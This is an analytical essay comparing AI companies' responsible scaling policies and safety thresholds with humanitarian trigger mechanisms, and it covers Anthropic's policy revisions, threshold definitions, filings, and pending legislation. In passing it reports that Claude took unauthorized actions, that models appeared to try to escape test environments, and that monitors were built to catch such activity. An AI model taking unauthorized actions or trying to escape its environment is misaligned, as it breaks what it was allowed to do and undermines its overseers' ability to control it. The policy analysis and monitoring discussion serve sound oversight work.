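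Whether one company's pause reduces risk depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose four companies have equal market shares, and each rival's models carry twice as much risk per user as Anthropic's. If Anthropic paused and its customers moved to the rivals, average risk per user would rise from 1.75 times Anthropic's level to 2 times, an increase of 14%. But if the pause also reduced the rivals' risk by more than an eighth, for example by easing the race, average risk would fall. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so this effect can't be ignored, though neither side of the debate has a good estimate of its size.

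### Is a promise that can be rewritten a commitment?

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei's own account makes that reliance easy to believe. He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If a promise helps a company hire people, withdrawing it later harms those who believed it.

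In Anthropic's defence, it could always revise the policy, and it warned in the 2024 version that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. The published promise therefore depended partly on other companies. But the warning applied to a rival that had passed a threshold or was about to, and when Anthropic made the change in February, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while others continued without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

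Karnofsky replies more broadly that such policies were always meant to lead to regulation. A company can try out a rule, discover which parts are impractical, and give lawmakers a tested draft rule that would bind its competitors too. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now require AI companies to publish safety frameworks, and that the voluntary policies helped shape those rules.

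Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accuses AI companies of stalling regulation for years. He told Axios that the race between them might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

Karnofsky's reply explains the purpose of these policies well but doesn't answer the complaint about reliance. It also implies that voluntary policies are most useful if companies test the difficult parts. Anthropic tested the easier part of its policy in 2025 and replaced the most difficult part before anyone could see whether the company would follow it. Lawmakers therefore learned that a company will install classifiers when a rule requires it, but not whether one will pause.

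### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The threshold for automated AI research matters most in the new policy because it defines a "highly capable" model. It has also been the hardest to define:

| Date | How Anthropic defined or changed the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
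| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The overall pace must actually accelerate; offsetting a slowdown from other causes doesn't count |

Some of these changes made a large difference. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, according to Quartz. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the company would have passed it by its staff's own estimates. In April, Anthropic confirmed the stricter meaning, which also fits the February wording better. But a reader who had assumed the looser meaning would have thought Anthropic had raised the threshold just after appearing to cross it.

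Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. In the second case, AI must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

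In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold improvement.

The last version of the threshold excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI models restored it to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before.

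### What happened when Anthropic met it

Anthropic disclosed in a share-sale filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

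The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version of the same report that the factor was 1.97. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so this was another zone of ambiguity. Anthropic resolved it by looking ahead to future models, which is a sensible way to gain lead time because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast as they could a flood forecast, because it has not published which models it considered or how much acceleration it expected.

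Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Under its own plans, Anthropic has to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty
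- publish risk reports on all this, with outside review

The company had launched the security projects by April and finished the bug-bounty goal in October, so crossing the threshold led to less new action than the word "trigger" suggests. The industry-wide recommendations are far more demanding. They call for strong evidence that top-tier states can't steal a model, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse it, and that the model itself doesn't have dangerous goals.

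It is also unclear whether the promises about competitors now apply, because they depend on a highly capable model that exists or will exist imminently. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day's finding was based on future models and the general trend. The two statements are compatible, but if those future models are not imminent, even the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead would not yet apply.

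Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Tegmark and his institute criticised the race towards AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz's reading of the first filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), suggests why the company would find it hard to stop: its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, investors are paying for the same development that the threshold is meant to detect.

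Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down in some ways. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training and releases, though neither was stopping altogether. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training.

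These pauses count against the view that Anthropic rewrote its policy just to avoid ever slowing down. They resemble the World Bank's decision to release cash for Ebola when its bonds paid nothing. In both cases, people used their discretion to do more than the written rules required. However, a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

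### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two early policies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table gives OpenAI's framework as revised in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as it stood later that year:

| | Threshold | Response | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the normal pace, observed or expected | Security work, monitoring and reports | Delays only in the cases described above |
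| OpenAI | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, or AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | Stronger security and a review of the safety case | Treats some measures as recommendations to the whole industry |

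OpenAI's framework has the strictest response, a halt, but also the latest threshold. If progress accelerated steadily, Anthropic would have to act once it reached twice the normal pace, while OpenAI could wait until it had stayed at five times the 2024 pace for months. By then, much of the acceleration would already have happened. OpenAI also has an earlier "High" threshold, but it leads to extra safeguards rather than a halt.

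Google DeepMind adds early-warning tests, with alert levels that a model should reach before the dangerous capability itself. The sixfold margin that Anthropic dropped was based on the same idea. All three companies make some allowance for careless rivals, so one company that ignored safety could weaken the others' commitments.

### The policies compared with a flood trigger

The Bangladeshi flood plan had independent forecasts, a threshold agreed before the season, a detailed list of actions, money set aside and a cheap first stage. Anthropic's policy has some of these features:

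| Design choice | Policy before 2026 | Policy since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | The company | The company, with outside review in some cases |
| Who can change the threshold? | The company | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose, and the board approves |
| Is the action specified? | Yes for ASL-3, but largely not for higher levels | Yes for the company's own plans, loosely for delays |
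| Can the company afford it? | Yes for ASL-3, unknown for higher levels | Yes for its own plans, doubtful for the industry-wide measures |
| Does it start in stages? | Yes | Partly |

Measurement has improved most. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publicly disagree with Anthropic's conclusions, as METR did, but they can't declare that a threshold has been met.

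Control over the threshold remains the weakest part of these commitments. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The board must consult the Trust about changes but doesn't need its consent, and Mowshowitz reads the share-sale filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. A new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

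Frequent revision can be reasonable. Malawi's drought insurer had to correct its model, and some of Anthropic's changes fixed similar mistakes. A notice period would allow corrections and still protect people who rely on the policy. For example, changes that strengthen a threshold could take effect immediately, while those that weaken it could take effect after six months and exclude models already in training.

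At the higher levels of its old policy, Anthropic had promised to act but had not worked out what it would do, whereas the World Bank's pandemic fund had money but no approved plan for spending it. In its new policy, Anthropic suggests, but does not adopt, adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. A company could then begin the slow security work while the evidence was still ambiguous.

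### What laws and bills would change

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. This makes some promises enforceable, but each company still chooses its thresholds and does most of the measuring. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

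Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy eight weeks after the law took effect, which shows how little the law restricts a company that wants to revise a voluntary policy. The company meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may not cover a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The penalties are small too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and its framework requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for the smallest of these companies, one fine is less than a day's revenue. A pause could easily cost more, although a company would also have to consider repeated fines and reputational damage.

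The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a real trigger. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria with a safety margin. They must also estimate when they will reach the next level. They still write their own thresholds, but they have to justify them to a regulator that can demand information, restrict a model or impose fines. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' sales, which is enough to matter in a decision about a short delay.

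In the United States, Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three federal proposals that were pending in early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, so a company would no longer be the only judge of its own threshold. They differ in what else they require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
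- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would change the default most. A company would have to wait for approval, so an ambiguous test result would delay the release unless the regulator was satisfied, much as a flood trigger puts the burden on anyone who wants to wait. The act would be less useful against dangers that arise before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act covers that stage better, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time.

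Amodei also wants legislation. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace development generally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a more detailed framework on pace. Support from a leading developer makes such a law more likely to pass, but lawmakers should set the thresholds themselves, since a developer would prefer limits it expects to meet.

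### Where the comparison with aid breaks down

The most important difference is who loses money when the trigger is met. In Bangladesh, the agencies received money, so any temptation was to exaggerate the flood. An AI company that declares a dangerous capability may have to spend money and lose customers to rivals, so it is tempted to find the evidence inconclusive. It is more like the investors in the pandemic bonds, who lost money when an outbreak met the conditions. The World Bank had an independent firm calculate whether those conditions were met.

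A company has a strong reason to keep its test results ambiguous if meeting a threshold would require an indefinite pause, and less reason if it would require only reports and security work. Anthropic may have found it easier to announce in November that it had met the threshold because its revised policy did not require it to stop. A government that wants both honest measurement and a strong response therefore has to separate the job of measuring from the job of responding.

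The cost is also harder to cap. The Bangladeshi plan had a fixed budget and everyone knew what it would buy, but nobody knows how long an AI developer would have to wait for adequate safeguards, especially if they require research that might fail. A company's pause may also achieve little if its rivals continue, whereas early cash helps a flooded household even if no other agency acts. A law that applied the same limits to every developer in a country would remove much of the competitive loss, but covering foreign developers would require an agreement that governments could verify.

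Short, automatic pauses avoid most of these problems. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff to worrying model activity and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has a similar system that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. The response is specific, causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, and it happens unless someone can show that it is unnecessary. The company still controls the monitor, but it has much less reason to set the threshold too high, because a false alarm interrupts a test instead of stopping a product launch.
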